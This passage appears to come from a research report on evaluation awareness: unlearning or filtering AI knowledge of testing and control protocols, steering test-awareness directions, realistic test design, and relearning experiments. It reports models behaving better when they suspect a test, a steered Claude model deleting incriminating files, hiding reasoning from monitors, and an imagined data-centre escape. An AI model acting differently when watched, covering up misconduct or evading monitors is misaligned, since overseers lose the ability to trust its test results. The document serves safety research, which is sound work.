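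Removal can also help by making a model's knowledge unreliable. Roger imagines an AI trying to hack its way out of a data centre when 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities it remembers are fake. It doesn't know which ones are real, and trying a fake one would probably get it caught. A developer could plant such fakes by training the model on invented facts. The simplest version, Deeb and Roger's training on wrong answers, did not work, and Roger also notes ethical problems with the approach. The model might present the invented facts to users as true, and a company that taught its AI falsehoods would find it harder to make promises the AI believed.

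He also considers filtering the pretraining data so that the model never learns the information. The filter would have to remove enough that a large model couldn't guess the rest, without harming its performance on related tasks. It would also have to work on the first large training run, because experiments on small models are an imperfect guide.

### Variants of one model

Some AI systems need dangerous knowledge for their work, such as knowledge of deceptive alignment for alignment research or of software vulnerabilities for network defence. Roger therefore proposes that a developer train one model and then make variants with or without particular sets of information. With filtering, the developer would instead start with a base model that lacks all the specialised knowledge, and then improve its abilities in selected areas.

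The same could apply to knowledge about testing. A model that answers customers' questions about their electricity bills doesn't need information about how AI companies run safety tests, but a model that designs those tests does. A coding model is a harder case, since some programmers will ask it to write tests for AI systems.

Using separate model variants would limit knowledge about testing to fewer systems. But evaluators would have the least reason to trust test results from the variants that have this knowledge, and some of those variants would be helping to design the tests that other models face. A developer would need a different way to check the variants that know about testing.

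### Making the reasoning visible

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make unlearning more durable. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the result by training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The paper suggests using this approach to remove knowledge of data-centre security, of AI control protocols (procedures for limiting the harm an untrusted AI could do), and even of the fact that the model is an AI system.

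They anticipate the objection that a capable model would derive the knowledge again. They reply that reasoning about a subject is harder without experience of it, and that some details, such as the exact security measures around a data centre, may be difficult to derive at all. They also expect a period in which models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but cannot yet recover the removed knowledge. Finally, they argue that a model is easier to detect if it needs more reasoning or tool use to do something dangerous.

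Readers debated this last reply in the comments under the post. One participant argued that unlearning would force even very capable systems into longer and more explicit reasoning, which a monitor could catch. Another objected that halting the model whenever it starts to re-derive something forbidden creates pressure for an instance that escapes notice. It might do so by luck or by steganography, which here means hiding the forbidden reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The answer was that halting a chain of thought creates no such pressure unless developers also use the halts as a training signal.

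Suppose a model does 100 tasks and works out a forbidden conclusion in 20 of them. A monitor catches and stops 18 of these. Of the 82 tasks that finish, two involve the conclusion, or about 2.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without monitoring. Both of those runs escaped notice, as the objector feared, but the model's weights haven't changed, so there is no reason to expect more of them in the next hundred tasks. If the developer then trains the model to behave more as it did in the 82 finished runs, such runs could become more common, because training will favour whatever allowed a run to finish. That could be not drawing the conclusion, or drawing it where the monitor won't detect it.

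So the answer is right about a fixed model, but its condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A developer who picks one version of a model over another because it sets off fewer alarms is selecting for fewer alarms, even without training. The same selection can happen if transcripts that passed the monitor end up in a later model's training data.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the paper's authors, applies the argument to tests. Its example is a model that has a hidden goal of infiltrating safety research but doesn't know where researchers hold their discussions or "what evaluation environments look like". This ignorance would limit the harm it could do. Even if it reasoned its way to the missing knowledge, overseers could catch it more easily, as long as models still write their chains of thought in ordinary language. The author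 also doubts that robust removal can take little compute, because a network's weights support many abilities at once and removing one ability for good means rebuilding much of the rest.

In a test, the evaluator wouldn't have to stop the model, but could set aside any result where the model's reasoning showed it working out that it was in a test. A model that already remembered what tests look like might recognise one without writing anything down. Even after removal, though, the remaining runs could include some in which the model didn't recognise the test and some in which it did so without writing it down, and the evaluator couldn't tell them apart. The benefit of removal therefore depends on how often a model reaches the conclusion without writing it down.

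### Which testing knowledge removal could reach

Roger's examples don't include knowledge about tests. Only some of that knowledge resembles his examples of facts about an AI system's situation, which he considers hard to rediscover. Those examples are arbitrary details, like the names of people at a company. The table compares his scheme with the four layers of testing knowledge.

| Testing knowledge | Closest match in Roger's scheme | Reason |
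|---|---|---|
| Developers test AI systems | Possible to rediscover with thought | Companies test most of their products, and the model may know that it is one |
| Tests usually look a certain way | Partly hard to rediscover, partly beyond removal | Many conventions are arbitrary, but a model can notice that a scene in its prompt is implausible |
| Particular tests have names and contents | Hard to rediscover | Reasoning alone can't recover the exact wording of a question |
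| This is probably a test | Beyond removal | The model infers it from the prompt |

Removal looks most useful for knowledge of particular tests, which Millidge would withhold even from trusted systems. Evaluators can get some of the same benefit by writing new tests and keeping them private, so removal would add most where they want to keep using a published test, for instance to compare new models with old ones.

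Removal could also make the model less confident that it is being tested, even if it can't stop the model from considering the possibility. Suppose the model assumes that half of its prompts are tests, and then sees a cue that is four times as common in tests as in real use. If it knows what the cue means, it should raise its estimate of the chance of a test to 80 per cent, but otherwise the estimate stays at 50.

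Whether this matters depends on how likely a test must seem before the model behaves well. If a model behaves well only when it thinks a test is more likely than not, removal that lowered its estimate from 80 per cent to 50 would expose it. A more cautious model, which behaves well whenever it puts the chance of a test above 10 per cent, would behave well at either estimate, so the evaluator would learn nothing new about it. However, the cautious model would also have to behave well in much of its real use.

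According to Roger, an advantage of removal is that developers can check whether it worked. They retrain the model on some of the removed facts and see whether its accuracy improves on the others. The facts must be independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help the model guess the rest. Birth dates are independent in this way, but much of the knowledge about how models are tested isn't. A model that relearns that evaluators invent fictional companies for their tests may guess that they also invent emails and employees. Better accuracy could then mean either that the information was still in the weights or that the model guessed well.

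### Filtering since 2025

Developers have shown that large-scale filtering is feasible for other dangerous subjects. In 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in filtering information about weapons from pretraining data. A classifier scored how harmful each document was, and Anthropic removed those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold makes the model safer but less useful. Anthropic left open how precisely such a filter can target harmful information when the same science also has legitimate uses.

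*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering made models resistant to later retraining on the dangerous material. But the filtered models could still use the information when it was in their prompt, which is one of the limits Roger had predicted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. In its experiments on medical knowledge, filtering became more effective as models got larger. This somewhat eases Roger's worry about small-scale experiments, since small models would have understated the benefit here. However, medicine contains many facts that nobody could guess, so the trend may not hold for knowledge as general as the idea that companies test their products.

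O'Brien has since turned to text about AI safety. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* discusses measuring how much material on control and evaluation protocols pretraining data contains, with the aim of filtering it out. In a later experiment, O'Brien, Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover pretrained models from scratch with and without information relevant to subverting human oversight, including subversion strategies and descriptions of the defences against them. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This is encouraging for Millidge's proposal because it suggests developers could use a much narrower filter than one that removes every machine-learning paper. However, a model can know less about a subject and still reason about it.

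Some researchers have considered filtering out text about AI for a different reason. A model that reads many stories about misaligned AI may come to behave like the AI in those stories. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested removing almost all discussion of AI from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. O'Brien, who worked on the study, recalls that this made the model modestly better behaved in a simple evaluation. Adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI helped far more, so the team didn't make filtering a central recommendation. Their preferred approach lowered average performance on seven ability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points.

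These results concern how the model behaved, not what it knew about tests, so they are only weak evidence against filtering out testing knowledge. But they give developers a reason to prefer a method that may undermine this filtering, since a model can learn that people sometimes watch from a story about an AI that behaves well when nobody is watching.

Broad filtering has another drawback. A model that has read little about AI will be a poor adviser on AI policy and a poor research assistant, as Millidge's critics would expect. It may also be worse at recognising what people would count as misbehaviour by an AI, because the filter removes much of the writing on that question.

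The amount of text to filter is also growing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. O'Brien notes that, without filtering, future models will train on detailed post-mortems of the incident, though he considers it unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. The post-mortems describe the evaluation as well as the attack, so a model trained on them would also learn about testing. Researchers who want an AI's help in preventing a similar incident would need a variant trained on the post-mortems.

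## The argument for changing the belief or the test instead of the knowledge

If a model can always work out again that it is probably being tested, a developer could try to prevent that belief instead of removing the model's knowledge of testing. The developer might suppress the belief inside the model while it runs, or write a test that gives the model little reason to form it.

Changing the belief or the test lets the model keep its knowledge of testing, which it needs for some jobs. Suppressing the belief also spares the developer the search for supporting facts that deep unlearning requires.

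### How steering works

A model's activations tend to differ in a consistent direction depending on whether the prompt looks like a test or like real use. Heidari and colleagues use a simple method to find this direction and shift the activations along it.

They start with 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They record the activations at one layer for the last token of each prompt, subtract the evaluator version from the real-user version, and average the differences:

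v = (1/16) Σ (a_real − a_test)

Dividing v by its own length gives a direction of length 1, written v̂. While the model works on a new prompt, they replace its activations a at that layer with

a + α m v̂

where m is the average length of the model's activations over a set of prompts, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards "real user" and a negative α pushes it towards "evaluator".

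Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for the real-user prompts and (1, 2) for the evaluator prompts. The difference is (4, 0), so v̂ is (1, 0). If m is 5 and α is 0.4, steering adds 2 to the first number, and an activation of (1, 7) becomes (3, 7). The second number, which might represent the subject of the question, stays the same. Real activations have thousands of numbers and represent many concepts in overlapping directions, so steering along one direction usually disturbs others.

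The strength is therefore hard to get right. At high strengths the models' output deteriorated, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) spread the steering over six layers instead. At each layer they added a vector 10 per cent as long as the activations when steering towards evaluation, and 12 per cent as long when steering towards deployment, because these settings had the most effect without reducing performance.

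When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "evaluator", the models' stated awareness of a test rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering towards "real user" did not consistently lower it. This is only weak evidence against suppression, because the models hardly ever mentioned a test even without steering, and a fair trial needs a model that often does.

### Three open reasoning models

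Donnelly and colleagues describe earlier work which found that steering test awareness changes safety-relevant behaviour, but that the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model. The researchers in that earlier work used three openly available models that write out their reasoning: QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen. They trained a probe on passages in which the models' reasoning expressed suspicion of a test, then edited the models to push against the direction the probe had learned. On 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the share of responses that expressed suspicion fell to zero for all three models, from 22.9 per cent for QwQ, 13.0 per cent for Qwen3 and 7.1 per cent for Distill-Qwen.

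Compliance with these requests did not change significantly, as judged by a language model. The researchers thought that long, partly compliant answers might be hard to judge, so they built 150 pairs of tasks with a clearer outcome. Each task was a request to use a tool for something harmful, such as forging a university transcript. In each pair, one task named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". A model counted as complying if it filled in the tool's fields. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model complied with.

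| Model | Institution | Unsteered | Steered away from test awareness | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ | Invented | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, which fits the idea that some models misbehave because they think nothing real is at stake. By contrast, Qwen3's compliance with the real-institution tasks roughly doubled when the researchers suppressed its awareness, so believing it was being tested may have made it comply less. But Qwen3 also complied slightly more when they steered it towards awareness. If steering had only strengthened or weakened that belief, compliance should have fallen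 in that case.

Suppressing test awareness before a safety test would therefore make two of these models look safer and the third more dangerous. An evaluator couldn't know in advance which effect it would have on a new model, so there is no standard correction for results from unsteered models.

### Suppression in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic had a much better subject in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often wrote that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment with 100 "honeypot" scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave for its own benefit without anyone noticing. In one, the model plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from emails that a scan will soon uncover its misconduct, but that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested in over 80 per cent of the scenarios and misbehaved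 in none.

Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the AI as being tested and another describing it as having a conversation. The other ten were features found with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many parts that researchers can label by the kind of text that activates them. The labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Over the course of training, four of these features had become more active on tests for misbehaviour.

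Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing significantly less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent of the scenarios, but most directions gave rates between 1 and 5 per cent or left the rate at zero. The typical effect is smaller than the highest rate suggests, because that rate is the top result of 14 attempts and Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible.

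Strongly suppressing any set of features might make a model misbehave by damaging it. Anthropic checked this by suppressing ten random features of the same size. This reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misbehaviour, so general damage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The effect of suppression varied a lot between tests. Without suppression, the model mentioned testing in all 50 scenarios that tempted it to sabotage research, and it never misbehaved. Suppression raised misbehaviour to a few per cent. On a test involving financial crimes, the model mentioned testing only 10 per cent of the time, and it never misbehaved, whatever Anthropic suppressed. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios, so Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor even under suppression. An earlier training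 snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the finished model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, and that it also improved for other reasons.

In the scenario with the incriminating files, the unsteered model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the testing direction, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated suspicion of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't reason aloud about the deletion, whereas unsteered Claude models usually do reason aloud when they misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have made the model act without considering the ethics, or just made it reason worse.

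Anthropic also can't rule out that some of its directions mix awareness of a test with good behaviour. If a direction represented both "this is a test" and "behave ethically", suppressing it would cause misbehaviour even in a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The prompt pairs never mention good or bad behaviour, which makes this less likely. Even if awareness does cause the good behaviour, the model need not be scheming, since recognising a test might just remind it of its principles.

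Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 and ran automated audits of the steered model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of tests led to "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour. He agrees with Anthropic that this recognition isn't yet distorting the results much, but he expects later models to recognise more tests and say so less often, partly because it will be too obvious to need stating.

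### Recognising a test and acting on it

A direction that separates test prompts from real ones may combine the model's recognition of the situation with its choice of how to respond. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (ICML 2026) separates the two in a model trained to behave differently in tests, using "context probes" for recognition and "behaviour probes" for the choice of response.

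Steering the model with one of the context probes made it behave more as it would in a test, without a matching rise in how often it mentioned being tested. So a model can, in principle, recognise a test and act on that without saying so. Further experiments suggested, though, that stating the conclusion reinforces the change in behaviour.

The paper also tried nine steering directions on Kimi-K2.5, which showed the most evaluation awareness of the open models it surveyed. Four of these copied Anthropic's methods, but only the contrast between fiction and reality worked on Kimi, and it changed both the model's awareness and how harmfully it behaved. In Anthropic's audits of Sonnet 4.5, the same contrast was one of the two directions that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The Kimi result makes it more plausible that this direction represents something about harm as well as tests.

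A new direction, which the paper calls an evaluation-awareness nudge, could raise or lower Kimi's awareness of being tested. Harmful behaviour fell at every strength, whether awareness went up or down, so the change in awareness can't be the whole reason. An evaluator who used this direction to hide a test might therefore see less harm than the unmodified model would do in real use, and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

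### Whether the belief is really gone

A model might reach a suppressed belief by another path. If the steering removes the general feeling that a scene is fictional, the model could still infer from an impossible date in an email that it is being tested. It might also have several internal representations of being tested, and the developer might have found only one. Anthropic suspects that some features in Sonnet 4.5 may relate to saying that it is being tested, and others to recognizing it.

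In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams show that removing only the words about a test from a model's reasoning can achieve little. They used models trained to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in test-like settings than in real use. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. The gap in type hints between the two settings was still 65.3 per cent in a small Qwen3.5 model and 7.0 per cent in a Nemotron model.

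Steering can do more than this. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained a model to have the same habit, then reduced its test behaviour by steering it towards deployment. But researchers had given these models a single simple habit, and one that a model picked up in ordinary training might be more complicated.

Results from models without such training are mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes work with OpenAI that edited a model's reasoning. Removing thoughts about evaluation increased the model's covert misbehaviour and inserting them reduced it, though neither edit changed the behaviour completely. Donnelly and colleagues cite other work on open models in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers.

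A developer also cannot confirm that suppression worked by counting how often the model mentions a test, because a model may mention tests less often yet identify more of them when asked. According to figures from the UK AI Security Institute that Donnelly and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5 per cent.

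Reading the belief from the activations would be better if it worked reliably. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed a prompt was a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the activations when the sign would appear, using three kinds of interpretability tool. None was reliable, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues such as the form of a test question.

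It is also unclear how much suspicion a developer should leave in a model. In 9.5 per cent of a sample of real user conversations, the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B suspected that it was being evaluated, though some of the conversations resembled attacks on its safety training. A test is meant to predict what a model will do in real use, where it is sometimes suspicious, so a developer who steers the model until all suspicion disappears may be testing a more gullible model than the one people will use.

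Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it works only while the developer applies it. This is convenient for testing, because the developer can switch it off afterwards and release the original model. But the test predicts the released model's behaviour only if steering brought the model's state during the test close to its usual state in real use. The developer could instead release the model with the steering on, but a model that takes every scenario to be real would be easier to trick. *Out of Alignment*, an article by the news site Futurism, quotes Anthropic's argument that it is better for a model in an outlandish real situation to raise doubts than to "play along with potentially harmful actions".

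### Making tests more believable

An evaluator without access to a model's activations can still change what the model reads. The crudest method is to tell the model in the prompt whether it is being tested. In the experiment with the section sign, Donnelly and colleagues found that the sign appeared in 5.0 per cent of answers to one set of harmful requests, and in 94.3 per cent when the prompt said it was an evaluation. But the same statement raised the rate only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent on a set of workplace scenarios. Telling the model that it is not being tested may also look odd, since real users rarely say so.

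The usual alternative is to make the test more realistic, and existing safety evaluations had plenty of room to improve. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct correctly classified them as tests, which suggests that even this now-old model could detect that they were artificial.

Adding detail to a test doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to recognize it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave at work, awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. An evaluator could reproduce a hospital's email system down to the signatures, and the model might still find it implausible that a hospital would let it decide alone whether to delete the only copy of an audit.

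The same paper found that awareness of being tested disappeared, even in capable models, when the system prompt no longer contained metacognitive instructions, which tell a model how to think about its own thinking. This change is easy to make. It could work because an employer would seldom give such instructions, so their presence suggests a test. Or the instructions may prompt the model to examine its situation, in which case removing them would leave it able to recognise the test but less likely to consider whether it is in one. A real task that happened to require reflection might then lead the model to suspect a test again.

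An accurate scenario can also look fake to a model, because the model's knowledge stops at some point in training. Hobbhahn says that models are sometimes so confused about dates that evaluators have to adapt the scenario to the date the model believes it is. In one test, his team wanted OpenAI's o4-mini to believe something about its successor. The model refused to accept that an o4 or o5 existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so the team changed the whole set-up until the model found the story plausible.

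So evaluators sometimes have to choose between an accurate scenario and one that the model will believe. Fitting the scenario to a model's false belief may make the test work, but an accurate prompt in real use could then make the model suspicious in a way the test didn't. Evaluators also have to redo this work for each model, because a newer one will have different mistaken beliefs. Hobbhahn says that persuading the model it isn't being tested is now a separate stage of building a test, and that good tests take much longer to build as a result.

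Tests also need to be varied. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of tests about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage that the developer Simon Willison quotes, the company explains that the model had often said it was being tested. Because the tests were many variations on three basic scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the others as tests, even where it hadn't said so.

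The most convincing test would be one that a model could meet unchanged in real use. The model could not then work out from the prompt whether it was being tested, although it might still suspect a test if it believed that tests were common. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argues that some of Anthropic's tests already come close to this, and that Sonnet 4.5 improved on those too. He takes this as evidence that awareness of being tested wasn't the main reason for its better scores. Such tests are easiest to build for ordinary requests. A test of whether a model would help to cover up a poisoning has to stage an event that hardly ever happens, which gives the model a reason to suspect a test.

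Hobbhahn worries that all of these methods could make awareness of being tested less visible without making it less common. If an evaluator rewrites a scenario until the model stops mentioning a test, the model may still suspect one.

### Why situational awareness may be here to stay

Some people doubt that anyone can do much about situational awareness outside tests, because the information that lets a model understand its situation also makes it useful. A programmer who wants help with a large project gives the model the code, its change history and an explanation of the project's purpose. With less of this information, the model would know less about its situation but would also write worse code. Commercial incentives therefore almost entirely favour giving models more context.

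On this view, measuring situational awareness is also much less useful as a warning, because recent models clearly have a great deal of it. In a test, it still makes sense for evaluators to leave out context, give the model false information or intervene in its activations. In real use, this would be worthwhile for only a few jobs, such as blind review, where the reviewer must not know whose work it is judging.

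## Whether removed knowledge is gone or only hidden

Suppose a developer uses an unlearning method to remove a model's knowledge of AI testing, and the model later says again that it is probably being tested. The model may have worked this out from other things it knows, as the derivation argument predicts. Or the method may have left the old knowledge in the weights and only stopped the model from using it. The knowledge could then return without any reasoning, and its return would not be evidence for or against the derivation argument, which is about what happens after knowledge has actually been removed.

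### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger built a test to tell removal from hiding. Their standard, that the weights should carry no information about the right answer, has a formal version:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer to a question, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is its weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you guess the other. Nobody can calculate mutual information directly for a network with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the information.

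One test starts with facts that give no clues about one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. The researchers make the model unlearn all of these facts, then split them at random into a large group T and a small group V. They retrain the model on T and question it about V. If it can answer questions about V, the retraining must have undone whatever was stopping it from using facts it still had.

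They measure the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

If the original model gets 80 per cent of V right and the unlearned model gets 72 per cent, the recovery rate is 90 per cent. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25 per cent right by guessing, and its recovery rate in this example would be 31 per cent.

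Deeb and Roger tried to remove four sets of facts, mostly from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In each run they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The table gives the recovery rates at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent.

| Facts | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
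|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Exam questions from unrelated subjects (MMLU) | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions related to weapons and attacks (WMDP), with overlapping ones taken out | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Under 35% for two methods, high for RMU |

Gradient difference and RMU had looked successful before the retraining because both had sharply lowered accuracy on the target facts. Even when Deeb and Roger exceeded the limit on damage, applying RMU to the historical dates so harshly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought most of the dates back. They also tried RepNoise, which was designed to withstand retraining, but after searching through more learning rates they recovered as much accuracy as they did by fine-tuning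 the original model.

A test like this could also miss knowledge that is still there. To check, Deeb and Roger put facts in a known part of a model. They taught it random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent right, and then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on other people's birthdays was still 82 per cent. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 per cent.

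This is reassuring, but the model was artificial. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that a method only hid the facts, while a low rate is weaker evidence that it removed them.

### The corrected birthdays

In an earlier version of the paper, the invented birthdays also came back. After a reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment, most of the birthdays no longer came back after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

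A recovery rate under 35 per cent is close to what a model would get without knowing any of the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen the birthdays, it got at most 31.2 per cent of the held-out ones right. So two fairly simple methods seem to have removed information from the weights. The question is why they worked on invented birthdays but not on the dates of real events.

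The birthdays may be easier to remove because they are isolated. Nothing else the model knows depends on an invented person's birth year or hints at it, so the model has to memorise each one separately. This may also mean that retraining the model on some birthdays does not help it recover the others. Alternatively, the birthdays may be easier to remove because the model learned them late, in a short round of fine-tuning after pretraining. As Deeb and Roger suspected, such training may change a network only superficially, in ways that are easy to reverse.

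Roger finds the isolation explanation plausible but doubts it, because the exact year of a historical event also seems fairly isolated. If isolation were the cause, recovery should be lowest for the birthdays, higher for the historical dates, higher still for the biology and cybersecurity questions, and highest for the exam questions. Instead, recovery was about the same for everything the model had learned in pretraining, and only the birthdays differed. Roger also thinks the evidence that fine-tuning is shallow has grown stronger since the paper came out.

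The model with the two halves gives a further reason for doubt. The birthdays it learned were just as random, yet retraining it on some of them restored the others, so isolation alone doesn't prevent retraining from restoring facts. Isolation could still make them easier to erase. A cleaner experiment would scatter the invented birthdays through the pretraining text and test whether they were harder to remove, though the text might have to repeat them many times before the model learned them.

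Deeb and Roger therefore warn that researchers who teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them may overestimate how well their methods would work on knowledge from pretraining. The warning applies to Wu and colleagues' experiment with the invented family, since their models also learned about the family through further training. Removing a real fact and the facts that support it could be harder than their results suggest.

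### Relearning from text that lacks the answers

Deeb and Roger retrained on facts from the same collection as the ones they were trying to recover. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used text less closely related to the removed knowledge. They first made a model unlearn dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Then they collected public articles on the general subjects of 15 benchmark questions, had a GPT model write background paragraphs from them, and made sure that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any of the test questions. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model's answers scored an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 10. After retraining on the paragraphs, they scored 6.2, close to the original model's score.

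A capable model might reason from general biology to some of these answers, so this experiment doesn't entirely separate hidden knowledge from derived knowledge. Another of Hu and colleagues' experiments separates them better. They made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" after it. The name must still have been in the weights, because the passages didn't include it and nobody could deduce from the behaviour of her friends that a girl is called Hermione.

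Hu and colleagues explain this with an experiment on lists of common first names, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark". They unlearned those lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". The model began to produce the pair again, although "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the retraining text. When the pair had originally appeared seven times, it came back in every output after 17 steps of retraining, but when it had appeared only once, it never came back. Gradient ascent and similar methods make each word in the forget set less likely, but they can leave the link between two words intact, so retraining the model on one word also brings back the other.

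Hu and colleagues found that training on related text restored more of the removed knowledge than training on gibberish. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence form matters more than subject. They re-examined a benchmark where subject matter had seemed to explain the results, and noticed that the closely related texts were also longer, so the model had received more training on them. When they gave each text the same number of training steps, most of the advantage disappeared. When the removed knowledge was of the Harry Potter books, even *Lorem ipsum* filler restored about as much as passages about Harry did.

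In their own experiment, Yoon and colleagues used a model that had learned about invented authors by fine-tuning. They had it unlearn ten of these authors, then tried to recover the ten full names. Retraining on other questions about those ten, such as where they were born, recovered fewer names than retraining on questions about the full names of different authors. They counted a name as recovered only if the model produced it exactly, which makes lucky guesses unlikely.

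Like the birthdays, these facts came from fine-tuning, yet they returned. So a developer may not be able to remove a fact even if the model learned it late. The strength of the unlearning may explain some of the difference, since Hu and colleagues found that longer unlearning made words harder to recover.

Newer methods withstand retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that retraining easily reverses the usual methods because they mostly alter the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Its own method alters directions in which they vary less, and less of the knowledge returns. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had unlearned five topics was retrained on two of them for 1,000 steps. It then answered only 9 of 60 questions (15 per cent) correctly on the other three. In the same study, an older method meant to resist relearning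 allowed accuracy to climb back to 58 per cent under a milder form of retraining.

Results like these weaken the claim that unlearning can only hide knowledge. But each comes from the people who designed the method, and RepNoise also seemed robust until Deeb and Roger tried more settings.

### Two models with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues asked whether making a model behave exactly as though it had never learned something is enough to remove the knowledge. They pretrained a small, 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, then pretrained a second model of the same design on the English alone. They call the second model the oracle because it behaves as a model without any Korean should.

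Next they trained two student models to copy the oracle's outputs on English and Korean text. One started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. By the end, both gave almost exactly the oracle's probabilities for the next word, so nobody could have told them apart by questioning them.

Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual learned it quickly. The student that started from random weights learned much more slowly, at about the same speed as the oracle. The same thing happened when they repeated the experiment with arithmetic, keeping addition and subtraction and removing multiplication and division.

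This comparison is more informative than a recovery rate alone, because the oracle shows how fast a model learns Korean with no prior knowledge of it. The formerly bilingual model learned it faster, so its weights must have kept something useful for Korean even though its outputs showed no sign of it. Tests of outputs alone therefore cannot establish that a model has lost a piece of knowledge.

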